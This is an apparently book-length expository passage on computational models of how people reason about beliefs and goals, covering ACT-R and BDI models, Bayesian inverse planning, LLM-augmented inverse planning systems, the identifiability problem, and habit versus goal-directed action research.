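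Arslan, Taatgen and Verbrugge (2017) ran one of the clearest tests of an ACT-R model in *Five-Year-Olds’ Systematic Errors in Second-Order False Belief Tasks*, a study of children's reasoning about beliefs. They derived their prediction before they collected the data.

The children heard a story about a brother and sister, Murat and Ayla. Murat puts some chocolate in a drawer and leaves. Ayla moves it to a toy box without noticing that Murat is watching through the window. Later, when both are away, their mother moves it to the TV stand. The experimenter then asked the children where Ayla thinks Murat will look for the chocolate.

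The right answer is the drawer, because Ayla does not know that Murat saw her. A child who only considers where Murat will look should say the toy box, and a child who ignores both characters' beliefs should say the TV stand. The mother's part in the story separates these two mistakes, which lead to the same answer in the standard version.

Arslan and colleagues built two ACT-R models of how children learn to answer. In one, each strategy is a rule whose utility falls when it gives a wrong answer. The simplest strategy starts with a much higher utility than the others, but repeated failure lowers it to about the level of the next one, and the choice between them then depends on random noise. This model predicts that children who get the answer wrong will choose the TV stand and the toy box about equally often. In the other model, each strategy is a memory, and a wrong answer strengthens the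 memory of the next more complex strategy, so the child moves from the TV stand to the toy box and then to the drawer, which is the right answer. Over 100 simulated children, this model used the middle strategy 60 per cent of the time by about the 12th attempt and always answered correctly from about the 50th. It predicts that children who get the answer wrong will mostly choose the toy box.

The researchers then tested 72 children aged five and six. Only 17 per cent of the answers were correct. Of the wrong ones, 65 per cent were the toy box and 29 per cent were the TV stand, and in the remaining 6 per cent the child gave no answer. The result favours the second model over the first, but the second model had predicted no TV stand answers. Arslan and colleagues attribute these answers to distraction or limited working memory, and show that a different noise setting changes the predicted percentages.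 An earlier study of five- and six-year-olds had found the opposite pattern, with about 60 per cent of answers ignoring both characters' beliefs and only about 20 per cent of the toy-box kind.

The experiment could have counted against one ACT-R model but not against ACT-R itself, because the alternative was also an ACT-R model. If the children had split evenly between the two mistakes, the result would have favoured that alternative.

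CRIBB, a model of children's reasoning that Stefan Wahl and Hans Spada published in 2000, is a rare case in which psychologists tested a model based on BDI. It simulates the steps a competent child takes to work out what one person believes about another's belief. According to Arslan and colleagues, the simulations predicted that explaining such a belief takes more complex reasoning than predicting it, and an experiment with children aged six to ten supported this prediction. CRIBB does not model children's mistakes, and Wahl and Spada suggested using an architecture such as ACT-R to do so.

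### Pilots, players and crowds

Most belief-goal-plan models of adults come from applied work, where the usual test is whether the simulation is useful. By the mid-1990s, military researchers were building simulated pilots, including TacAir-Soar, which ran on Soar, and SWARMM, an Australian model with BDI agents. Soar pilots later took part in a US Air Force exercise with 5,000 agents, including human pilots. This is strong evidence that an explicit program can cope with a large and unpredictable world, but it does not show that the program would make the same choice as a particular pilot in the same situation.

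Norling (2008) complains in *What Should the Agent Know?* that reports on such systems seldom explain where the pilots' knowledge came from. She set out to provide a method for acquiring such knowledge, using expert players of Quake 2, a game in which players hunt one another through a building and collect weapons and armour. She had three volunteers play a tournament, interviewed them and built BDI models of two of them.

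Norling used the first interview to map the phases of a player's game and the goals in each. Later interviews covered invented situations, such as hearing a fight nearby just after returning to the game, and incidents the player remembered. Norling then searched the answers for goals, plans and beliefs, and asked more questions wherever the model had gaps. One player explained that the sound of a lift means someone may be coming up, so it is time to throw grenades into the shaft. The player also sent up an empty lift as a decoy, then ran round and shot whoever was attacking it. Norling turned these remarks into two plans and a belief linking the sound to the lift's location.

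The method picked up differences between people. Both players said they kept fighting while they had enough health, but "enough" meant about 60 per cent for one and about 25 for the other. A model that gave both the same threshold would have misrepresented at least one of them. In the interviews, players talked about moving to a doorway but not about the constant small corrections they made with the mouse, so Norling had to fill that gap from other sources. She warns that experts cannot reliably describe the parts of their thinking they are not conscious of.

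Norling's paper supports BDI as a notation for what experts say about their play, but it gives no figures comparing the models' play with that of the people they were based on. *Informing a BDI Player Model for an Interactive Narrative*, a study of players of the interactive story *Anchorhead*, did make a comparison. Profiles based on observing the players improved a BDI model's performance, but the players' self-assessments did not provide accurate data for their profiles. The thesis *Methodology for eliciting, encoding and simulating human decision making behaviour* avoids relying on self-assessment by recording people's decisions in a simulated environment and translating them directly into BDI agents.

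Simulations of whole crowds may not need to model individuals realistically. *A multiagent urban traffic simulation* (2012) uses simple BDI agents for people's decisions in a crisis, and states that the crowd must behave correctly but each agent need not be psychologically realistic. *Modelling Bushfire Evacuation Behaviours* (2019) also adopts BDI, and criticises neural networks because the reasoning behind a particular behaviour is hard to explain. This is a reason to prefer a readable model, but it isn't evidence about how people in a fire reason.

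### What a good fit is worth

Even a close match to human data may be weak evidence for a model. In *How persuasive is a good fit?* (2000), the psychologists Roberts and Pashler argue that a good fit means little unless we know which results the theory could not have fitted, how firmly the data rule out those results, and whether those results were likely in the first place. They could find no theory in the history of psychology that was supported mainly by good fits and led to demonstrable progress.

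The equations for Ana's memory illustrate the problem. If an experimenter measures how long she takes to recall the closure at two moments, and she doesn't use the fact in between, a modeller who may choose both F and d can match any two recall times exactly, provided the second is longer. The perfect fit therefore shows only that she got slower. If d is fixed at 0.5, the second recall time must be 2.4 times the first, a prediction that could easily turn out to be wrong.

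An ACT-R model from 2002 reproduced children's change from failure to success in simpler false-belief tasks, in which they have to predict where someone with a false belief will look. Berthiaume, Onishi and Shultz (2008), in *A Computational Developmental Model of the Implicit False Belief Task*, object that the model changed only because its programmers raised the probability that a rule would succeed. *Cognitive Models for Machine Theory of Mind*, which defends cognitive models, adds that the programmers wrote the rules by hand for the questions in that task. Later ACT-R models matched children's gradual improvement well, but they used two extra parameters, one representing brain growth.

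Berthiaume and colleagues trained 56 neural networks instead. The networks first predicted that a person would search where the object was, and later where the person had last seen it. No one adjusted a parameter to produce this change. But the early stage appeared only when the training included twice as many true beliefs as false ones, and not when the numbers were equal. The researchers reasonably defend this ratio on the ground that most beliefs are true. They still had to choose it, though, so training moved some of the designer's choices from the rules to the data.

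ACT-R's developers reply that they do not fit each experiment separately, because every step in a model has a duration that must also work in models of other tasks, including arithmetic, driving and memory. A modeller also cannot make the architecture press a button in response to a light in under 100 milliseconds, or do mental addition and multiplication simultaneously as fast as it can do either alone. The developers reported that undergraduates at Carnegie Mellon University were building models that predicted absolute response times without estimating any parameters from the data.

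That is a good answer where modellers keep to the standard values. Arslan and colleagues did so for everything except noise and the recall threshold, which have no standard values, and they made their prediction in advance. *Strong theory testing using the prior predictive and the data prior* (Vanpaemel, 2020) holds that a fit supports a theory only if the theory might plausibly have failed, and their work meets much of that condition. But as Stocco and colleagues note, ACT-R predicts nothing until someone adds knowledge and skills to it. The developers constrain the architecture, but the modeller still writes rules for each task. This is the problem of irrelevant specification again, and after a failed prediction the modeller may change only the rules.

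The most common ways of scoring these models, correlation and average squared error, do not put ACT-R on the same scale as learned models scored by negative log-likelihood. Stocco and colleagues looked at 15 journal papers on ACT-R from the previous two years and found that none used likelihood, the probability that a model gives to what people actually did. They show that one can estimate the likelihood of any ACT-R model by running it many times, and then compare models with a penalty for each free parameter, though this penalty does not count the hand-written rules.

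## Inferring beliefs and goals from what someone does

The models in the last section start from what a person knows and wants, and produce an action. Ana's neighbour, who sees her walk past the station, has to work in the opposite direction, from her action to what she believes and wants. In one account of how people do this, which cognitive scientists call inverse planning, the observer asks which beliefs and goals would have made the action sensible, and treats those as the likely explanation.

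Inverse planning is a theory about how the neighbour interprets Ana's actions. In this theory, the neighbour has a rational-agent model of Ana, which explains her actions as sensible ways to reach her goals given her beliefs. Ana may or may not choose her actions that way.

### From the action back to the mind

The observer first needs a rule for how likely each action would be if Ana had a particular belief and goal. Most versions use this one:

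P(action | belief, goal) ∝ exp(β × value)

In Ana's case, the value of an action is minus the number of minutes she expects it to take. The number β (beta) sets how reliably she picks the better option. If β is zero, she chooses at random, and if it is very large, she almost always takes the quickest route. In between, she makes some mistakes, small ones more often than large ones.

Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each belief and goal once the observer has seen the action:

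P(belief, goal | action) ∝ P(action | belief, goal) × P(belief, goal)

The last term is the prior, which is how plausible the neighbour found that belief and goal beforehand.

Suppose the neighbour sets β at 0.2 per minute and considers three explanations. On most mornings Ana thinks the trains are running and wants to get to work, so she expects the journey to take 20 minutes by train and 35 by bus. But she may have heard that the line is closed, in which case she expects the journey to take 60 minutes if she tries the station first. Or she may think the trains are running but want to visit the bakery by the bus stop, which is 15 minutes away by the bus-stop road and 20 by the station road.

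If Ana thinks the trains are running and wants to get to work, the bus is 15 minutes worse, and the probability that she heads for it anyway is 1/(1 + e^3), or 0.047. If she thinks the line is closed, the bus is 25 minutes better and the probability is 0.993. If she wants the bakery, the bus-stop road is 5 minutes better and the probability is 0.731. The neighbour multiplies each probability by the prior probability of that explanation, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

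| Explanation | Prior | Chance of heading for the bus | After she heads for the bus | After she passes the bakery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks the trains run, wants work | 0.80 | 0.047 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| Thinks the line is closed, wants work | 0.10 | 0.993 | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| Thinks the trains run, wants the bakery | 0.10 | 0.731 | 0.35 | 0.05 |

The last column adds a second observation, that Ana walks past the bakery without going in. The neighbour thinks this has a probability of 0.1 if she wanted the bakery and 0.95 otherwise. Although the observation isn't directly about trains, it makes the closure more likely because it nearly rules out the rival explanation that she wanted the bakery.

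The result depends heavily on β. If the neighbour considered Ana a careless commuter and set β at 0.05, the probability that she thought the trains were running and wanted to get to work would still be 0.66 after she headed for the bus. The neighbour would conclude that she had probably made a poor choice. With β at 1, the probability of that explanation would fall close to zero, and the closure and the bakery would be about equally likely explanations.

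### Dots in a maze

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) tested this idea on human observers in *Action understanding as inverse planning*. They showed 16 people animations of a dot, described as an intelligent alien, moving through a simple maze towards one of three marked places, A, B and C. Each animation paused partway, and participants rated how likely each destination was.

Some of the mazes had a wall with a gap in it. When the dot went round the wall instead of through the gap, participants thought it was less likely to be going to B, because the gap was the shorter way there. A little later, the dot's latest steps were equally consistent with going to A or B, but participants still rated A nearly twice as likely. They were taking into account what the dot would have done earlier if it had been going to B.

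The researchers compared four models of the observer, which differ in how they would account for Ana stopping halfway to the bus stop and walking back. The first allows only one fixed goal, so the turn has to be noise. The second lets goals change, so Ana may have changed her mind. The third allows a stop along the way, so she may have gone out to post a letter. The fourth is a simple rule that ignores the earlier path and assumes that people are probably going to whatever they have just moved towards.

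In a second experiment, 16 people saw the whole path and judged where the dot had been heading at an earlier point. In a third, 23 people watched complete journeys and then predicted the dot's route from a new starting place. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and people's average ratings, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Model of the observer | Current goal | Earlier goal | Future route |
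|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Possible stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest movement only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The simple rule did almost as well as the best model in the first experiment, because on most paths the dot's latest movement pointed to the right place. The rule failed on the paths with a gap in the wall, where the earlier part of the journey mattered.

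No single model did best in every experiment. People seem to consider changes of mind in some tasks and errands in others, and inverse planning does not specify in advance which they will consider. The researchers specified the possible kinds of goal themselves, much as an ACT-R modeller writes rules for each task. The fitted chance that the dot would change its goal at any step also differed between experiments, rising from 0.25 in the first to 0.65 in the second. Observers clearly expect other people's goals to persist to some extent, but these figures do not establish how much.

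### Food trucks and false beliefs

The dots could see the whole maze, so the models did not need to represent mistaken beliefs. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) added mistaken beliefs to the model. In its animations, a hungry student leaves an office on a campus with two parking spots, where Korean, Lebanese or Mexican food trucks could be parked. The student can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far one. The student walks past the Korean truck, looks round the corner, finds the Lebanese truck and goes back to the Korean one.

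Most people who watch this animation conclude that the student likes Mexican food best and expected to find the Mexican truck round the corner. That truck never appears in the animation, so observers can reach this conclusion only by considering the student's beliefs and desires together.

The model does this by multiplying four probabilities:

P(B, D, P, S | A) ∝ P(A | B₁, D) × P(B₁ | P, B₀) × P(P | S) × P(B₀, D, S)

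A is the student's action, D is what the student wants, S is the actual situation, and P inside the brackets is what the student sees. B₀ is the student's belief before looking, B₁ is the belief afterwards, and B stands for both together. If we read the formula from right to left, the observer starts with a prior over beliefs, desires and situations, works out what the student could see from where they are standing, updates the student's belief accordingly, and calculates how likely the action would then be. This last step uses the same exponential rule as in Ana's case, with β fitted to the participants' ratings.

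In the first experiment, 16 participants watched 78 scenes and rated how much the student liked each truck and what the student had expected to find in the far spot. In the second, another 176 people, recruited online, used the path of someone looking for lunch to try to work out the locations of food carts that were hidden from the participants. Baker and colleagues compared their full model with two simplified versions and with a set of movement cues, such as how far the student had moved towards each truck.

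| Model of the observer | Desires | Beliefs | Hidden carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| The student always knows the truth | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Movement cues only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

An observer needs to consider both that a person may hold false beliefs and that walking takes effort. Versions of the model that left out either one could not predict the belief ratings at all, and they also did worse on desires.

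The movement cues are a stronger alternative because they predicted the belief ratings as well as the full model did. But they needed 10 fitted weights for this and a new set of 48 for the carts, where they still did much worse. The full model needed little adjustment between the two tasks, which is better evidence for it than its fit to either experiment alone.

Two details weaken the result somewhat. The researchers excluded five of the 78 scenes from the analysis because no rational student would have behaved that way, so the study does not show how observers interpret irrational behaviour. The high correlation for desires also comes almost entirely from differences between seven broad types of scene, such as going straight to the near truck or checking the far spot first. Within each type, people's desire ratings barely varied, and the model's predictions had almost no relation to them.

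Neither study is evidence about how people choose their lunch, because the researchers drew the paths themselves and no real student was making a choice. Baker and colleagues suggest that people may expect others to act rationally even in settings where nobody does, which would explain why demonstrations of human irrationality are so surprising. They do not claim that observers carry out the multiplication above. Their theory of the observer is at what Marr called the computational level, and they mention simpler procedures that could give similar answers, such as guessing the student's desires first and the beliefs afterwards.

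The two studies support the view that explanations in terms of beliefs and goals come naturally to people and follow a fairly exact logic. Designers can use such explanations to help users understand a machine.

### What infants expect

Children expect others to act sensibly from an early age. Gergely, Nadasdy and colleagues (1995), in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, relied on the fact that infants look longer at things that surprise them. They repeatedly showed one-year-olds a small circle jumping over a rectangle to reach a large circle, until the infants lost interest. Then the researchers removed the rectangle. Infants looked longer when the small circle made its usual jump than when it went straight across, even though they had never seen it take the straight path before.

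In a control group, the rectangle stood behind the small circle from the start, so the jump never served a purpose. These infants showed no difference in looking time. They seem to have formed no expectation about a circle that jumped for no reason.

The title of that paper describes infants as taking the "intentional stance", the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for predicting something by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Csibra and Gergely, who co-wrote it, later argued for a simpler reading in *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998). They propose that the infant relates only the action, the state it leads to, and the physical obstacles. Under this proposal, an action makes sense if it is the most efficient way to reach that state given the obstacles. The infant does not need to suppose that the circle wants or believes anything.

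Ana's neighbour could often use this simpler method. If the line really is closed, the closure and the location of Ana's office are enough to explain why she takes the bus. The method fails if the trains are running and Ana has misheard the announcement, because nothing in the actual situation makes the bus a sensible choice. The neighbour then has to explain the choice by Ana's false belief that the line is closed. Csibra and Gergely think that children come to understand beliefs by extending the earlier, simpler method in this way. In *Teleological reasoning in infancy* (Gergely and Csibra, 2003), they add that the principle of efficient action stays the same throughout.

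Csibra and Gergely acknowledge that the infant experiments don't show which of the two readings is correct. They suggested a test that nobody had yet run, on autistic children who have difficulty with questions about other people's beliefs. If seeing an action as efficient depends on attributing mental states, these children should not be surprised by the pointless jump.

Csibra and colleagues (2003) extended the finding in *One-year-old infants use teleological representations of actions productively* by using a screen to hide the place where an obstacle might be. Twelve-month-olds who saw the circle jump there looked longer if the screen was then removed to reveal nothing, as though they had assumed something was in the way. Nine-month-olds did not. Inferring a hidden obstacle from a jump is the same kind of inference as working out the position of a hidden food cart from someone's path.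 Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2005), in *Bayesian Models of Human Action Understanding*, showed that an inverse-planning model could reproduce several of the infant results, at least qualitatively.

One possible objection to the early experiments is that the infants had watched odd or infrequent actions. Scott and Baillargeon (2013), in *Do Infants Really Expect Agents to Act Efficiently?*, therefore showed 16-month-olds an ordinary scene in which a person could reach for either of two toys. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Babies Expect People to Act Efficiently*, the infants looked longer when the person chose the toy that took more effort to get, and when the person reached for a toy under an opaque cover rather than one under a transparent cover.

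*Teleological Stance*, a student thesis by Wik (2021), pooled 15 papers covering 1,020 infants aged 3 to 15 months. The average difference in looking time was moderate (0.43 standard deviations) where the earlier action had been efficient, and close to zero in the control conditions. Wik also found signs that journals had favoured positive results, so the true effect may be smaller.

### Letting a language model suggest the explanations

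In the maze and food-truck studies, the researchers supplied the list of possible beliefs and goals. Ana's neighbour has no such list. Ana might be avoiding a former boss who waits on the platform every morning, and a formula won't generate that possibility, but a language model can. Several systems from 2025 use a language model to generate possible beliefs and goals, then choose between them with an explicit calculation.

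*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) describes a method called LAIP. It uses a language model to generate hypotheses about someone's preferences and estimate the probability of each action under each hypothesis, then applies Bayes' rule using ordinary arithmetic. In one test, a person walks towards a Japanese restaurant, finds it closed, and goes back to a Chinese one. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the language model, LAIP assigned a probability of 48 per cent to the best of 20 hypotheses, that the person likes Japanese food best, then Chinese, then Mexican. GPT-4o alone assigned it 1 per cent when asked directly and 12 per cent when prompted to follow LAIP's steps in a single answer.

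The arithmetic mattered most for weaker language models, which often got the answer wrong when they had to combine the probabilities themselves, even though their own estimates were reasonable.

Gelpí and colleagues compared these results with an ideal calculation and had no human ratings for the restaurant tasks. They did have human scores for a set of questions about people searching for things in an apartment. GPT-4 alone answered 34 per cent correctly, LAIP with GPT-4 67.5 per cent, and people 74 per cent. The gap between LAIP and people varied widely by type of question. When the person searching had a false belief, people scored 77 per cent and LAIP 47 per cent. When the person had just updated a belief, LAIP scored 80 per cent and people 65 per cent. A system that answers correctly where people make mistakes may be better at inferring beliefs, but it is not a better model of a human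 observer.

*Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) describes LIRAS, a system that relies more on the planner. A language model that can also read images, Google's small Gemini 2.0 Flash, turns written instructions and pictures into a formal description of the scene and of the person's possible beliefs and goals. A planning program then works out how good each action would have been under each possibility, and the system uses Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each possibility is given what the person did.

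The researchers tested LIRAS on the original food-truck scenes and several other tasks, and compared its answers with people's ratings. The table shows some of the correlations.

| System | Truck beliefs | Truck desires | Keys that work once | Keys that work repeatedly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIRAS | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| LIRAS without the planner | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash alone | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
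| OpenAI's o3 alone | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.52 |

The last two columns come from a game in which a player collects coloured keys to open doors and reach one of several gems. Changing one sentence of the instructions, so that a key could open more than one door, changed which gem people thought the player was after. LIRAS reproduced this change much better than o3 did. On three other versions of the game, o3 matched LIRAS or did slightly better. It was also slightly better at judging how much an astronaut disliked different kinds of ground.

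In the row without the planner, the language model had the same formal description of the scene as the full system but had to draw the conclusions itself. This version did little better than Gemini alone, so most of the full system's improvement came from the explicit planning and inference. This is evidence that a small language model benefits from a rational-agent model when it has to judge people as people do. It is weaker evidence about language models in general, because o3 was already close on most versions of the game, and OpenAI and Google have since released far stronger models.

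Ying and colleagues also had to simplify the tasks. The system reads each picture one grid square at a time, and its instructions have to list the available actions and explain basic rules, such as that nobody can walk through a building. A human observer doesn't need the pictures broken up or the actions and rules spelled out.

### When different minds produce the same behaviour

We could not determine what Ana wants even from a complete record of her journeys. In the formula for her choices, β and value appear only as a product, so changing the sign of both leaves the probability of each choice the same. Suppose that Ana dislikes every minute of travel and that β is 0.2. Suppose also that another commuter enjoys every minute of travel but has a β of −0.2, so she tends to choose whatever she likes least. For a 35-minute bus ride, the formula gives exp(0.2 × −35) for Ana and exp(−0.2 × 35)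 for the other commuter, which are equal. The same is true for every route and in all weather, so the two would behave identically.

This is known as the identifiability problem. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described a simple form of it in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000). Every way of behaving is optimal for a person who cares about nothing, so indifference is consistent with any observed behaviour. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued that an observer who does not know how rational a person is cannot separate the person's goals from the person's way of pursuing them, even with further observation. They also argued that preferring the simplest explanation does not help. The perverse commuter's description is hardly more complicated than Ana's, since the two differ by two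 minus signs.

One reply is that observers start with assumptions. Baker and colleagues compare the problem to vision, where many different scenes could produce the same image but people see only one. Their observers assume that people prefer shorter routes and tend to choose the better option, and that actions usually have their intended effect. These assumptions are enough for a model of how the neighbour reasons, because the neighbour never considers the perverse commuter. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument is about whether the neighbour is right. They accept that assumptions of this kind are needed, but argue that nobody can derive them from behaviour alone.

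More evidence resolves some of the ambiguity. In the third maze experiment, a single detour might have been noise, but when the dot took the same detour from several starting points, people concluded that it meant to go there. Repetition can distinguish an errand from a slip because the two lead to different predictions about the next journey, but it can't distinguish Ana from the perverse commuter, who always act alike. A positive β allows for random slips, but not for errors that people make in the same direction every time.

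Both descriptions give the same forecast, so someone who only wants to predict what Ana will do doesn't need to choose between them. The route-planning assistant on her phone does need to choose, because it has to decide whether to offer her the fastest route or the slowest. It is reasonable to assume that she would like to arrive sooner, because most people would, but there would be less evidence for a similar assumption about an unfamiliar AI system. The assistant could also ask her, but then it would have to assume that her answer matches what she wants.

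## Where people depart from the rational-agent model

One Saturday, Ana sets out for the library but ends up outside the station, because she turns left at the corner as she does every weekday on her way to work. She doesn't want to go to work or believe that the library is at the station. A neighbour using inverse planning would wrongly conclude that she was catching a train.

Psychologists call an action a habit if a situation triggers it whatever the person currently wants. An action is goal-directed if it depends on what the person expects it to lead to and how much they want that result. A rational-agent model describes goal-directed action, so the more Ana acts out of habit, the less such a model explains what produces her behaviour. Watching her on a weekday wouldn't show whether she was acting out of habit or pursuing a goal, because she would go to the station either way.

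### Taking the goal away

Researchers distinguish habits from goal-directed actions with a test called outcome devaluation. They train an animal or a person to do something for a reward, make the reward unwelcome, then see whether the trained action continues. They give no rewards during this final stage, so the subject can't learn from experience that the action now leads to something unpleasant. A subject that stops must have combined a belief about what the action produces with a new judgement of the reward's worth.

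Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind regardless of what they did. They then used illness to give some rats an aversion to the lever food and the others an aversion to the free food. The rats averse to the lever food pressed less than the others, even though no food appeared during the test. The two aversions were about equally strong, so feeling ill could not explain the difference.

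Dickinson and others later found that rats with much more training kept pressing a lever for food they no longer wanted. Ana could not act this way in the program for her commute, because her plan for taking the train starts only when she has the goal of reaching work. A programmer could add a habit to this BDI program by writing `+at(corner) : true <- walk(station)`, which sends her to the station whenever she reaches the corner, but her goals would not explain that walk.

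In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported the same effect of training in people. Participants spent either one or three days pressing keys to earn two snacks, then ate one of the snacks until they had had enough of it. The three-day group kept pressing for that snack. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes five attempts to produce habits by training people for longer, including two close copies of Tricomi's experiment.

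| What people worked for | People | Shorter training | Longer training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding a shock | 74 | 2 trials per signal | 33 trials per signal |
| Avoiding a loud noise | 72 | 4 trials per signal | 48 or 96 trials per signal |
| Coins in a game | 43 | 32 trials per signal | 160 trials per signal |
| Chocolate and corn chips | 64 | about 1,900 presses | about 8,600 presses |
| Chocolate and popcorn | 51 | about 2,100 presses | about 11,400 presses |

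All five experiments failed. In the shock experiment, the researchers disconnected the electrodes from one wrist, and people's responses to the signal for that wrist fell by 74 per cent on average, compared with 2 per cent for the other wrist. Extra training made no reliable difference. The noise experiment came closest to an effect, but the group with the most training was no less flexible than the group with the least.

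People in these experiments did sometimes respond for things they no longer wanted, especially in the two that used snacks. Two other teams that repeated Tricomi's study saw this so often that they suggested one day of training had already created habits. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) offer the simpler explanation that many participants still wanted the snack, since someone who is full can sensibly earn popcorn to eat later.

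The researchers replaced the snacks with money, so that one of the two outcomes changed from a gain to a loss. Of the 107 people they analysed, 71 clearly adjusted their responses, and the proportion was higher after three days of training than after one. Those who adjusted less also tended to rate the devalued outcome as more pleasant, which suggests that some had missed or misunderstood the change. The correlation was modest (0.32), so other causes may also have contributed.

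There is some evidence on the other side. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* describes a game on people's own phones in which longer training did make players less sensitive to devaluation. Surprisingly, the more engaged players, who practised more and earned more rewards, were more likely to remain goal-directed.

Habits may also form in the laboratory without affecting what people do, because people with time to think can override them. Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026), in *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, gave two groups the same six days of training. Both groups then had to respond on a beep, with between 0.2 and 1.4 seconds to prepare. One group had to learn that the correct response to two of four pictures had switched. With less than half a second to prepare, that group was right 89 per cent of the time on the unchanged pictures and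 64 per cent on the switched ones. Most of these slips disappeared when the group had more time to prepare.

The other group had to stop responding to pictures whose outcome had lost its value. They succeeded about 83 per cent of the time even at the shortest delays, and extra time helped little. Time pressure therefore revealed a habit of choosing a particular response, but no comparable habit of pursuing an unwanted outcome.

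These tasks are short, and people pay attention while doing them. Outside the laboratory, habits took 66 days to form on average in a diary study that de Wit and colleagues cite. In another study they describe, people who habitually ate popcorn at the cinema ate even stale popcorn there, but not in a meeting room. Ana has made her left turn on weekday mornings for years, so it is more like the habit of eating popcorn at the cinema than like a response learned over three days of key presses.

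### Planning or repeating

Rewards can shape what people do without any reasoning about consequences. Researchers who study learning distinguish model-free learners, who repeat actions that were followed by reward, from model-based learners, who work out what each action is likely to lead to. Model-based choice is closer to reasoning from beliefs and goals.

The best-known attempt to measure the two in people is the two-step task, which Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) introduced in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*. On each trial, the participant chooses between two symbols, which we can call left and right. The left symbol leads to a pink screen 70 per cent of the time and to a blue screen otherwise. The right symbol does the reverse. Each screen offers a choice between two more symbols, each with its own chance of paying out money. These chances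 drift slowly over the session.

Suppose Ana takes part, chooses left, and gets the blue screen, which is the rare result. She picks a symbol there and wins. A model-free Ana is more likely to choose left again, because choosing left ended in a win. A model-based Ana is more likely to choose right, because she has learned that the blue screen has a good symbol and that right usually leads there.

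To put numbers on this, let every option start with a value of 0.5, and let a win raise the value of what Ana chose to 0.6. The simplest model-free learner applies that increase directly to left. A model-based learner applies it to the winning symbol on the blue screen, and then calculates the value of each first choice:

value = 0.7 × best option on its usual screen + 0.3 × best option on the other screen

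After the rare result, this gives 0.53 for left (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6) and 0.57 for right (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5). The table also covers a win on the pink screen, the usual result of choosing left. Its last row is a weighted average of the two learners.

| Learner | Left and right after a usual result | Left and right after a rare result |
|---|---|---|
| Model-free | 0.60 and 0.50 | 0.60 and 0.50 |
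| Model-based | 0.57 and 0.53 | 0.53 and 0.57 |
| 61% model-free, 39% model-based | 0.59 and 0.51 | 0.57 and 0.53 |

The weights in the last row are the medians that Daw and colleagues estimated from 17 people who each did about 200 trials. Wins made people more likely to repeat their first choice, but less so if the win had followed a rare result. Neither learner alone produces that pattern. The mix of the two learners varied from person to person, and simulated runs of Centaur on this task also range from mostly model-free to mostly model-based.

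Daw and colleagues also recorded brain activity. They expected signals in the ventral striatum, a region involved in learning from reward, to follow only the model-free values. The signals reflected both model-free and model-based values, and they reflected the model-based values more strongly in people whose choices were more model-based. This counts against a separate model-free learner in that region, although many later researchers still attributed the mixture in people's behaviour to two systems.

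### When the participants have the wrong idea

Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare challenged that reading in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* (2020). In *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, they recall that the study began as research on habits. In their first results, rewards sometimes made people less likely to repeat a choice, in a way that neither kind of learning could explain. They concluded that the participants had misunderstood the task.

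They rewrote the instructions as a story. In one version, the participant is a musician who flies by magic carpet to one of two mountains and plays for genies, who may pay in gold. The story explained why the carpet sometimes landed on the wrong mountain. With these instructions, evidence of model-free learning disappeared, and people on average behaved much like purely model-based learners.

Their simulations show why confusion matters. Suppose Ana wrongly believes that choosing left improves her chances on whichever screen comes next. After a win she will choose left again, whether or not the screen was the usual one. She is planning with a false belief, but the standard analysis would classify her as partly model-free. Conversely, Feher da Silva and Hare (2018) demonstrated in *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* that small changes to the design can make a purely model-free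 learner look model-based.

However, a larger replication with 59 people and the same magic-carpet story found a mixture again. Excluding people who failed a question about the instructions made no meaningful difference. For a second group, the researchers kept each symbol in the same place on the screen, so it always went with the same key. The influence of past reward was stronger in this group, as one would expect if some of this influence came from simple links between a symbol and a movement.

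The original figure of 61 per cent therefore does not measure how much people act out of habit. Some of it may come from confused planning, though how much is still unclear, and it may not reflect habit at all. According to de Wit and colleagues, two studies found that people who were more model-based on the two-step task adjusted better to devaluation, but that model-free scores were unrelated to how well people adjusted.

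### Thinking only when it pays

Even an Ana who can plan should not always do so, since planning takes time and effort. Some defenders of rational-agent models therefore count that cost in the calculation. In *Resource-rational analysis* (2020), Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths propose explaining people's thinking as the best use of their limited capacity to think. A resource-rational person chooses the strategy *s* with the highest

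E[value of the result of *s*] − cost of thinking with *s*

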